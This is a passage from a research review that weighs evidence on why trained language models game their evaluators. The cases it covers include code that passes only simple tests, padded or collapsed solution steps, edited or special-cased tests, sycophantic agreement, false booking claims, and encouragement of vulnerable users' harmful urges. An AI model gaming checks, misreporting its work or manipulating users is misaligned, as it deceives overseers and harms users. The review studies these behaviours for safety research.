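Wen and colleagues used a rule of this kind in the programming half of their study, counting a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. The problems came from APPS, a collection of programming exercises with an average of 34 tests each. The researchers fine-tuned Deepseek-Coder-7B on reference solutions and then trained it with PPO.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how raters check code. The raters often relied on their own tests, writing an average of 2.4 per program and avoiding complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Wen and colleagues therefore gave a program 1 point if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, compared with 0.63 between one rater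 and another and only 0.49 with full correctness.

Wen and colleagues identified the simplest tests by counting how many programs from the untrained policy passed each one. They therefore measured ease of change before training, which the studies of length and formatting did not. But their study can't test the concentration prediction. The reward gave the other tests no weight, so reward weights alone would predict the same result.

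Ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, judged programs for 250 problems. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. After the policy was trained, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points and their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent, although the programs' correctness barely changed. On problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training, they approved 29.6 per cent of the earlier programs and 47.9 per cent of the later ones. Approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so if correctness was constant, practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs.

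The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained policy's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds instead of 540) and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the untrained policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one pair, the trained policy's program passed every test the student tried, although it passed only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the untrained policy's program.

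The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each do one job) and higher cyclomatic complexity (the number of independent paths through a program). Students who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, and training had taught the policy to pass tests like theirs.

The two-test rule alone doesn't explain why the code became denser, because the reward did not measure readability. Chandna and colleagues, who did not rerun this experiment, suggest that length limits may have contributed. The training software cut off problem descriptions at 384 tokens, which truncated about a third of them, and capped programs at the same length. A program that exceeds the cap loses its ending and will usually fail the tests, so training may have favoured dense code whether or not it confused anyone. The cap plausibly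 explains the missing helper functions, which take extra lines, but it explains the higher complexity less well, because extra branches also take space.

The limits alone probably did not cause the false approvals. Wen and colleagues trained a second policy with a reward for passing all the APPS tests, and students judged its programs for 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, and false approvals increased much less than under the two-test reward. The same limits probably applied, in which case the difference came from the checker. This supports the weak-evaluator prediction, because the checker that ran more tests produced less gaming on the same kind of problem.

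Wen and colleagues found almost no increase in correct programs after training on the two-test reward, which fits the theory less well. A correct program passes the two simplest tests along with all the others, so ideal training on this reward would never make correct programs rarer, and would usually make them more common. Suppose a policy solves a problem in 35 per cent of its attempts and passes the two tests in 70 per cent. If it learned to pass them every time, and half of the passing programs were still correct, it would solve the problem in 50 per cent. Perhaps the policy already passed the simple tests on most problems it could solve, and learned to pass them mainly on problems it couldn't.

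### More steps or fewer

In mathematics, a grader can judge each step of a solution as well as the final answer. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used such a grader to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. The grader, a 14-billion-parameter language model without access to the correct answers, explained and judged each step in turn, then gave a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution. The model being trained marked where each step began and ended, so it could change the number of steps without changing the mathematics.

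Rahman and colleagues trained the policy with GRPO. The policy wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the algorithm made those that scored above the group's average more probable. They tried several scoring rules, and four of them led to different exploits.

| Scoring rule | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| 1 point if the grader's verdict is yes, with no rules about format | Add an unrelated problem that it could solve |
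| 0.6 × verdict + 0.4 × share of steps marked correct | Split its solution into more steps |
| Verdict, combined with points for each step divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step |
| 1 point for agreeing with the most common of its own 16 answers | Give the same wrong answer every time |

The second rule rewards extra steps whenever the grader finds an error. If a solution has ten steps and two are wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.8. Splitting the eight correct steps into 38 raises the share to 0.95 and the reward by 0.06, although both errors remain. In Rahman and colleagues' example, the policy solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later. Both solutions reached the right answer, but the later one used separate steps for operations as simple as rewriting a number.

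Under the third rule, a solution with K steps earns 1/K for each correct step and loses 1/K for each incorrect one. A fully correct solution therefore earns 1 point in total, however many steps it has. The incentive to use fewer steps comes from the algorithm's next operation, which subtracts the average step's points from each step's points before adding them up, so each additional step incurs another subtraction. Rahman and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the division by K, because a single correct step earns a full point while each of several correct steps earns only a fraction.

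For example, suppose that all 16 solutions are correct and have ten steps on average. The average step then earns 0.1. Before rescaling, a solution's total is

1 − 0.1 × K,

which is 0 for ten steps, −1 for twenty and 0.9 for one. Solutions with fewer steps than average become more probable, which lowers the average, and the same pressure continues until every solution has one step. In practice, the rule gives these step points a weight of only 0.2 and the verdict 0.8, but that was enough. The collapse occurred when Rahman and colleagues trained without a separate penalty on the number of steps.

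The number of steps moved in opposite directions under the two scoring rules, as each rule rewarded. This is strong evidence for the rule-change prediction, because the starting policy and the grader were the same and only the scoring rule differed. A general tendency of reinforcement learning to lengthen solutions, or a general preference for brevity, would have moved the number in the same direction under both rules.

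Another rule shows how a policy can weaken its evaluator. The rule used the verdict to decide whether to reinforce a solution, but left out any step whose mark disagreed with the verdict. The policy again learned to write more steps. As solutions grew longer, the grader missed more of their errors and marked nearly every step correct, which left the rule little to filter out.

The first rule in the table failed worst. With either grader that marked individual steps, the reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 rounds of training, while accuracy on competition mathematics fell almost to zero. In one case the policy failed a problem about walking speed, then multiplied a small matrix by a number, unprompted. The grader judged the multiplication and gave full marks.

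Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to solutions that contained more than one answer or any text after the answer. Training on the same kind of verdict then raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5 to 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent for training with a reward based on the correct final answers. The policy had been capable of improving, but under the original rule it could earn the same reward more easily.

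As in the PPO run with bold text and lists, the KL penalty (β = 0.001) was too weak for the experiment to show much about ease of change.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Testing the honest-alternative prediction requires comparing tasks that a model can solve with tasks that it can't. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that test finished models without training them further. These experiments can show when a model games a checker, but not which training signal taught it to.

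In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2, while a test passes only if it returns 3. They told the models to follow the instructions and to stop and report any contradiction. A program that passed all the tests had therefore broken the instructions, so the pass rate was the cheating rate. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a test or interfered with how the test compared values.

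With one altered test per task, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks from SWE-bench, which involve repairing large software projects. It cheated on only 2.9 per cent of tasks from LiveCodeBench, which are self-contained puzzles. The honest-alternative prediction can't explain this difference, because an honest pass was impossible in both sets. But the setups also differed, since the models had tools for running code and editing files on SWE-bench and no tools in the main LiveCodeBench runs.

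Zhong and colleagues used language models as monitors to look for cheating in 2,300 successful attempts at the original, solvable SWE-bench tasks and 550 at the LiveCodeBench ones. The researchers read some of the flagged attempts and found that most were cheating, so models sometimes cheat even when a task has an honest solution. But the flags don't provide a reliable cheating rate, because the same monitors caught only 42 to 65 per cent of the cheating on the impossible SWE-bench tasks, where every pass is a cheat.

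Even with a perfect monitor, a lower rate of cheating on solvable tasks would be hard to interpret. A model that solves a task at the first attempt never sees a failing test, so it has no reason to cheat. Strategic classification predicts the lower rate, but so does any account in which models cheat only after an honest attempt fails.

Zhong and colleagues also changed the honest alternative. In the standard setup, a model had to continue with the task even after noticing the contradiction. When models could instead end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating on SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. The OpenAI results resemble the honest-alternative prediction, because cheating declined once the setup offered an accepted honest response.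 But asking for help did not count as passing the tests, so the models were not simply choosing whichever action earned the higher score.

The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under the strictest ones. Its performance on the original tasks did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions.

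Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a similar sensitivity in newer models. Each programming problem had one faulty test, and the instructions forbade code written to pass it. GPT-5.6 Luna broke this rule 7 per cent of the time when working alone. It broke the rule in 30 of 68 cases when Vaid added a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, agents in teams with no record of their teammates' work broke the rule in 4 of 68 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case.

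No model in these experiments could pass the faulty test honestly, yet cheating rates ranged from zero to nearly half. The lack of an honest solution gives a model an opportunity to cheat, but whether it does depends heavily on the model and on what it is told about the checker in its instructions.

### Harder tasks

Varying a task's difficulty gives a more gradual comparison than making the task impossible. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, tested five models on a word-guessing game, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. At every level, a model could open a hidden file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's software. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the difficulty rose.

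This is among the clearer results supporting the honest-alternative prediction. The same kinds of exploit were available throughout, so the main change was how hard it was to win honestly. Each combination of model, game and level was played only ten times, which makes the individual rates imprecise, but the trend appeared in most combinations. Like the studies by Zhong and Vaid, this one involved no training.

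Zhong and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The easier a task had been in its original form, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. However, the contradictory tests left no honest way to pass at any level of difficulty, so only the work needed to cheat still varied. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model may need longer to understand a complicated project, even just to pass its tests. If so, difficulty made gaming harder in their study and honest work harder in Roth and colleagues' games, so the two results are compatible.

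In *EvilGenie* (2025), coding agents cheated far more often on ambiguous problems, where a reasonable solution may not be the one the tests expect. But there were only 9 ambiguous problems, compared with 145 unambiguous ones, so a few unusual problems could have produced much of the difference.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) provides evidence against the prediction. Its tasks ask agents to build machine-learning models and include shortcuts such as overlap between the training and test data. Judges classified the submitted solution as gaming in 57.1 per cent of their decisions across all tasks, but in only 16.3 per cent for a classification task with no signal in the data, where an honest model should do no better than chance. A simple version of the prediction implies more gaming on that task than on the others. But the tasks contained different shortcuts, which limits the comparison, and the one in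 the no-signal task may have been harder to find or use.

### When gaming takes over during training

These tests don't show whether training itself produces less gaming when the model can solve the problems it is given. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) provide some evidence in *SimHack*, from 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems. They trained two sizes of Qwen3 and left a loophole in the checker that let a program earn its reward without solving the problem. For each run, they recorded the first training step at which at least half of the programs used the loophole.

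Putting easy problems before hard ones made the gaming worse, even though the policy then starts with the problems it is most likely to solve. This fits poorly with the idea that honest success protects against gaming. The gaming may get worse because the hard problems then arrive together, when the loophole is the main source of reward. But the result doesn't directly test the honest-alternative prediction, because changing the order of the problems is not the same as changing how many the policy can solve.

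Deng and colleagues also looked at how often each policy used the loophole before training. Some policies that used it more at the start took longer to reach the halfway point, even though they had less far to go. The timing also depended on the learning rate and the number of attempts at each problem, and it varied between repeated runs with identical settings.

This is consistent with the formula for ideal training, which describes the end point of training, not its speed. But it shows that an exploit's initial frequency only partly predicts how easily a policy will acquire it. With more attempts per problem, the exploit took over earlier, probably because a rare exploit was more likely to turn up and earn a reward. What the policy learned on one problem also affected its behaviour on others, whereas the formula treats each prompt separately.

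These patterns were regular enough to predict. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast runs of the larger one. Its median forecast of when gaming would take over was off by about 11 per cent. When they used the simulator to choose a new order for the same problems, training continued for almost twice as long before gaming took over.

Models learn to use an exploit more easily when they know about it in advance. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) first trained four models on synthetic documents about the testing environment, including ways to exploit it. During reinforcement learning on code, all four began to game the tests, mostly with methods they already knew. Another version of the experiment described the exploits in the instructions and, in some runs, forbade their use. The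 prohibitions delayed and reduced the gaming but did not prevent it. Strict instructions had almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but GPT-5 was not being trained during that test. In these training runs, every successful exploit made the next one more likely, regardless of the instructions.

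## Agreement with the user

A test suite applies the same rule to every program, but people's ratings of a language model's answers can depend on who is asking, because an answer that pleases one user may annoy another who believes the opposite. A model might therefore earn higher ratings by telling each user what they want to hear, which AI researchers call sycophancy. Users are often right, so agreement is gaming only when the model endorses a claim it should have corrected and gets a better rating for it.

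### What raters and reward models chose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They measured four kinds of sycophancy and found that it was common to all five:

- feedback sycophancy, or judging an argument, poem or mathematical solution more favourably when the user claims to like it;
- backing down from a correct answer when the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?";
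- answer sycophancy, or shifting an answer towards the user's guess, even if the user is unsure of it;
- mimicry, or repeating a user's mistake, such as discussing a famous poem under the wrong poet's name despite being able to name the right one.

When users questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 admitted to a mistake 98 per cent of the time. GPT-4 did so least often, at 42 per cent.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether human feedback rewards sycophancy. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, and used GPT-4 to label how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the annotator chose. But annotators also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

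In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared truthful answers with sycophantic ones on 266 common misconceptions. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, using Claude 2's estimate of how likely each was to be true. For each misconception they prepared a convincing answer that agreed with the user, a bare correction, and a correction with an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer above the explained correction 45 per cent of the time. Crowd-workers, who could not look anything up, also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

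The 95 per cent is partly a product of the study's design. Each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details. The result may therefore reflect a preference for explanation as much as for agreement. On the other hand, the crowd-workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and people who do may be more likely to prefer an answer that agrees with them.

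Sharma and colleagues also tested the weak-evaluator prediction directly. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used different evaluators to select the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75 per cent of the answers selected by Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent for an ideal evaluator that always ranked truthful answers higher. The model and the questions were the same, so the difference came from the evaluator. Even the ideal evaluator selected some sycophantic answers, because it can't select a truthful answer if the model never writes one.

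### Some kinds rose and others fell

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry. During Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, feedback sycophancy and mimicry rose, but Sharma and colleagues report no rise in answer sycophancy. With an older reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose while mimicry showed no clear trend. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

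Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the exact condition under which training increases agreement. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the reference policy's answers that endorse it. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the endorsing answers and m₀ the same average over the others. Ideal training then changes the share of endorsing answers by

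p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) ÷ Z,

where Z is the average of e^(r/β) over all the answers. Endorsement becomes more common on that prompt if and only if m₁ is greater than m₀. Over a set of prompts, sycophancy rises if and only if the average of these changes is positive.

When the KL penalty is strong, the condition depends only on average rewards. The change is then approximately

p(1 − p) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for not endorsing) ÷ β.

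This is the formula behind the concentration prediction, gσ²/β, with p(1 − p) as the variance. If the reference policy endorses one false belief 50 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent of the time, and both have the same reward gap, endorsement of the first initially rises about 25 times as fast.

With a weaker penalty, a few answers with very high scores can reverse the effect of training on agreement. Suppose a policy agrees with a false claim half of the time. Every correction scores 1, nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth scores 2. With a penalty of β = 1, training reduces agreement from 50 to 38 per cent, because agreeing answers score only 0.2 on average. At β = 0.25, training favours the few high-scoring answers much more strongly, and agreement rises to 85 per cent. The same reward model can reduce sycophancy in one training run and increase it in another,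 depending on the penalty, which may help explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the annotators. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes their choices correctly, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. A majority preference for agreement does not guarantee a positive average. If annotators choose agreement 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are slightly negative.

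Shapira and colleagues took prompts containing a user's mistake and generated, for each one, 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The researchers then applied best-of-n selection to answers from a different model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the others. This confirms the predicted direction of change, but the experiment does not test whether agreement moves further when p(1 − p) is larger.

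### How strongly do people prefer agreement?

Counting all agreement as sycophancy makes human feedback look worse than it is. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how much each answer in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, crowd-workers choose between answers as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by real users. Community Alignment draws on annotators in five countries and was built to study differences in values.

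| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference (points) | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference for valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Sharma and colleagues analysed the HH-RLHF dataset, in which the preference for agreement was much stronger when the user made a valid factual claim than when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal one. Some of the preference they found was therefore probably for agreeing with users who were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that such data could still teach a model to associate agreement with reward more broadly, including when the user is wrong.

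The figure of 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because it comes from real users and claims that should have been corrected. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as on Chatbot Arena. But the two answers there usually come from different models, so users may have preferred the more agreeable one for other reasons.

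Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested whether changing the scoring rule changes sycophancy. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with language-model judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The rule-change prediction therefore holds here, but the effect is small.

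### How easy is it to agree?

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) came close to measuring how easily agreement can be changed, which the concentration prediction depends on. They studied 13 versions of open models, from pretrained base models to released assistants, including some saved between stages of training. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

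Yao and colleagues recorded how much more log-probability the model gave its own answer than the suggested one. If the model is the reference policy, the manipulation cost of switching to the suggested answer is β times this difference. For example, if the difference is 3 and β = 0.1, the suggested answer has to score 0.3 points higher than the model's own to offset the cost. The measurement isn't circular, because it uses only the model's probabilities before further training.

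A user's claim reduced the lead in every base model. Much of the effect came from merely mentioning an option, but stating it as the user's opinion reduced the lead by about one unit more. A claim also had more effect on these models when it came from a professor than from a stranger described as unreliable. Pretraining had therefore made it easier for the models to agree with a claim in the prompt, before any evaluator had rewarded agreement.

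Backing down in conversation has a different origin. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers. Every later version gave up correct answers more often, and the released assistants did so more than half the time on the questions they had been least certain about. The increase was already present after supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which no evaluator scores the model's answers, so strategic classification does not explain that early increase. The training examples may, however, have come from people or models that had learned to please.

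For RLHF, however, the fine-tuned model is the usual reference policy, and by that stage backing down was common enough to be easy to change. Preference training then made OLMo-2 back down more often and Tülu-3 less often. Both results are consistent with the concentration prediction, because ease of change affects how far a behaviour moves, while the reward determines its direction. But Yao and colleagues did not measure the reward for agreement or compare agreement with another feature, so their results show that agreement was fairly easy to change without showing that this is why it changed.

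Yao and colleagues show why a falling rate of sycophantic answers can mislead. Post-training made the margin by which models favored their preferred answer two to twenty times larger, so a claim in the prompt could overturn fewer answers even if it shifted the log-odds as much as before. The larger margins offered little protection in conversation. When the user replied with a wrong answer, OLMo-2 switched to it even on all the questions where its margin had been largest. The study mainly tested models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so larger models that reason first may behave differently.

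### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began to withdraw it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed the use of memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

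Suppose, for example, that the primary signal always scores agreement with a false claim 0.2 points below a correction, while user ratings score it 0.5 points above. The total reward favours correction if the ratings have less than 40 per cent of the primary signal's weight, and agreement if they have more. A modest change in the weights can therefore switch training from rewarding correction to rewarding agreement, even if neither signal has changed.

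OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy among its release checks and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that had learned to please raters would probably do well on such a test.

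The GPT-4o episode fits the rule-change prediction, since the model's behaviour shifted after the reward did, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the cause is less certain than the timing suggests. On 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". It published no comparison with a model trained without the new reward signal.

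### Two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on user ratings in a more controlled way. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, played by other language models or another copy of the same model. In each round of training, the latest version of the model produced new conversations.

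| Setting | The situation | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use or violence | To encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
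| Political questions | The question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

At first, every simulated user gave good ratings to the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by dividing its users into two groups. Each user's background text implied either that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, or that they could make their own decisions. Only the first, vulnerable group still rewarded encouragement.

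Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even without being told that these users were gullible, as long as something in their backgrounds distinguished them from other users.

Selective treatment of users is a sharper test of gaming than a general drift towards agreement. A policy might drift because training made it warmer with everyone, or because it copied an agreeable style from its examples, but these causes don't explain selective treatment as easily. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouragement gains 1 point with them and loses 1 point with everyone else. A policy that encouraged everyone would lose 0.96 points on average. Encouragement would raise its reward only if the policy limited it to the vulnerable users.

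Strategic classification predicts that a model will selectively game vulnerable users. The exact solution for RLHF reweights the answers to each prompt separately, so the number of vulnerable users doesn't matter if the prompt reveals who they are. The observed result is also unusually direct evidence for the weak-evaluator prediction, because the same policy faced evaluators who were easier and harder to exploit on the same kind of task, and it gamed the easier ones.

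Selective gaming can be hard to detect. The harmful policies often scored about the same as the original model on Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests, even when every user in training had been vulnerable. When only 2 per cent of users had been vulnerable, there was no difference in scores. The tests contained few of the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour, so a model could score well on average and still seriously harm a small group of users.

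Adding conventional safety data did little to prevent the behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. As the rule-change prediction implies, blocking one way to avoid a bad rating shifted the policy towards another that the filter was less likely to catch.

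The evidence supports the concentration prediction less well. The policy's agreement on political questions was already high before training and rose further, but most of the other harmful behaviours started near zero and still became common within a few rounds. If initial frequency measures ease of change, those behaviours should have been hard to acquire. This may be because milder versions were more common to begin with. A reply slightly more sympathetic to a harmful urge may get a slightly better rating, and each round can build on the last. A measure that counts only openly harmful replies would miss this gradual change.

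Williams and colleagues also had a trained policy write out its reasoning before replying. The written reasoning almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it often described manipulating users for their own good. The researchers caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its answers.

### What simulated users leave unproved

The experiment shows that a policy can learn to single out a small group that reliably rewards harmful behaviour, but not that 2 per cent of real users would reliably reward it. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and describe the action-advice setting as unrealistic because harmful choices lead to good experiences there. They also generated the two groups' backgrounds from opposite descriptions, which may have made the groups easier to tell apart than real people. Real ratings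 are probably less consistent, so careless or contradictory votes could hide a signal from two users in a hundred.

Williams and colleagues did not test their policies on real users, citing cost and ethics. They point instead to Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that training can make models mislead real people. But the raters' errors in that study may be due in large part to a reward model that was never given the story. A policy also has less opportunity to treat paid annotators selectively, since it usually has no information about who will judge its answers and can only learn what works on average.

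In real preference data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people who seemed less open to disagreement more strongly preferred agreeable answers, although the pattern varied between datasets. Training on such data could therefore reward a model for agreeing more with some users than with others, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the votes.

One study found that released models adjust their agreement to the user. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The users were synthetic and the models received no further training, so the result can't show whether ratings taught the models to respond this way. But it suggests that a policy trained on user ratings would start with some tendency to agree selectively.

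## Whether the pattern needs a strategist to explain it

Answers grew longer, arguments more convincing and models more agreeable when an evaluator rewarded these changes. These results support the four predictions to very different degrees. The table's fourth column matters most for the concentration prediction, which needs an independent measure of cost.

| Case | Evaluator | Feature that moved | Cost measured independently? | Prediction tested | Verdict |
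|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers (Singhal and colleagues) | Reward model | Length | Only a rough estimate from their sampling baseline | Concentration | Undecided: no second feature to compare |
| Formatting (Zhang and colleagues) | Reward model | Bold text and lists | Yes, from frequency before training | Concentration | Against, unless bold text earned far more points |
| Arguments about stories (Wen and colleagues; Chandna and colleagues) | Reward model, with or without the story | Persuasiveness, then accuracy after the repair | No | Honest alternative | Weakly for: the repair changed two things at once |
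| Shop assistant (Liang and colleagues) | Simulated customers, with or without the outcome | False claims about products | No | Honest alternative, weak evaluator | For |
| Programs (Wen and colleagues) | The two simplest tests, or all of them | Passing simple tests | Yes, from pass rates before training | Weak evaluator | For |
| Solution steps (Rahman and colleagues) | One grader under several scoring rules | Number of steps | No | Rule change | Strongly for |
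| Puzzles with loopholes (Roth and colleagues) | Game software | Cheating | No, but difficulty varied by design | Honest alternative | For, though without training |
| Misconceptions (Sharma and colleagues) | Reward model, or an ideal evaluator | Agreement with false beliefs | No | Weak evaluator | For, though without training |
| Backing down (Yao and colleagues) | Preference training of open models | Giving up correct answers | Yes, from behaviour at the previous stage | Concentration | Undecided: reward unknown |
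| GPT-4o update (OpenAI) | User ratings among other signals | Flattery | No | Rule change | Consistent, but several causes possible |
| Vulnerable users (Williams and colleagues) | Simulated users | Encouragement of harmful urges | Partly, from frequency before training | Weak evaluator, concentration | For weak evaluator, against concentration |

Most of the supporting evidence is for the rule-change and weak-evaluator predictions, which are the least distinctive of the four. No case clearly supports the concentration prediction. The evidence therefore leaves open whether "strategic" describes anything in the models or only the pressure that training puts on them.

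### A best response with nobody responding

One defence of the theory is that it doesn't need a strategist. Economists often describe people and firms as if they were maximising something, without claiming that anyone does the calculation. Milton Friedman gave this position its standard form in 1953, with examples such as the leaves on a tree, which grow as if each were seeking the most sunlight. Wang and Huang take the same view of language models. Their theory requires only that some objective of the right form could account for a model's behaviour, and they judge it by its predictions, not by whether it describes what happens inside the model.

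The training algorithm selects a trained policy's behavior. If padded answers score higher, training makes the policy pad more, even if nothing in the policy represents the evaluator or aims at a high score. Best response is just a mathematical description of the policy that ideal training would produce.

In this respect the theory may suit trained models better than it suits people. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, say it is an open question how well the best-response model fits real behaviour. They asked three OpenAI models to advise simulated people in five settings, including hiring and loan applications, without showing the models the scoring rule. On average, the advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical best response did, but it spread effort more evenly across features. Spreading effort is a sensible precaution for an adviser who doesn't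 know the rule. Concentrating on one feature is therefore not a sign of deliberation, since these models were explicitly working out a strategy and concentrated less than the theoretical best response did.

Wang and Huang suggest testing the "as if" claim with a consistency condition from economics, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, a shopper who buys basket A when basket B costs no more should not buy B after prices change if A is then cheaper. For a language model, the goods would be dimensions of quality and the money would be tokens. But a model can pass this test without responding to the evaluator. If it always spent half its tokens on reasoning and half on presentation, whatever the evaluator rewarded, its choices would be consistent.

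They also propose estimating λ, the evaluator's share of influence, by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation. But a model that became wordy in training may be wordy with everyone, so the estimate could be zero even if the evaluator had caused all of the wordiness. Its behaviour would differ only if it could tell when it was being judged, which the "as if" theory does not require.

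The "as if" defence applies to what a policy does after training under a given rule. It gives no reason to expect the policy to respond to a new rule before it is trained on that rule. A loan applicant who reads about a new threshold can start opening accounts the same day, whereas a policy shaped only by selection will not change its behaviour until developers retrain it.

### Shortcuts in the comparison data

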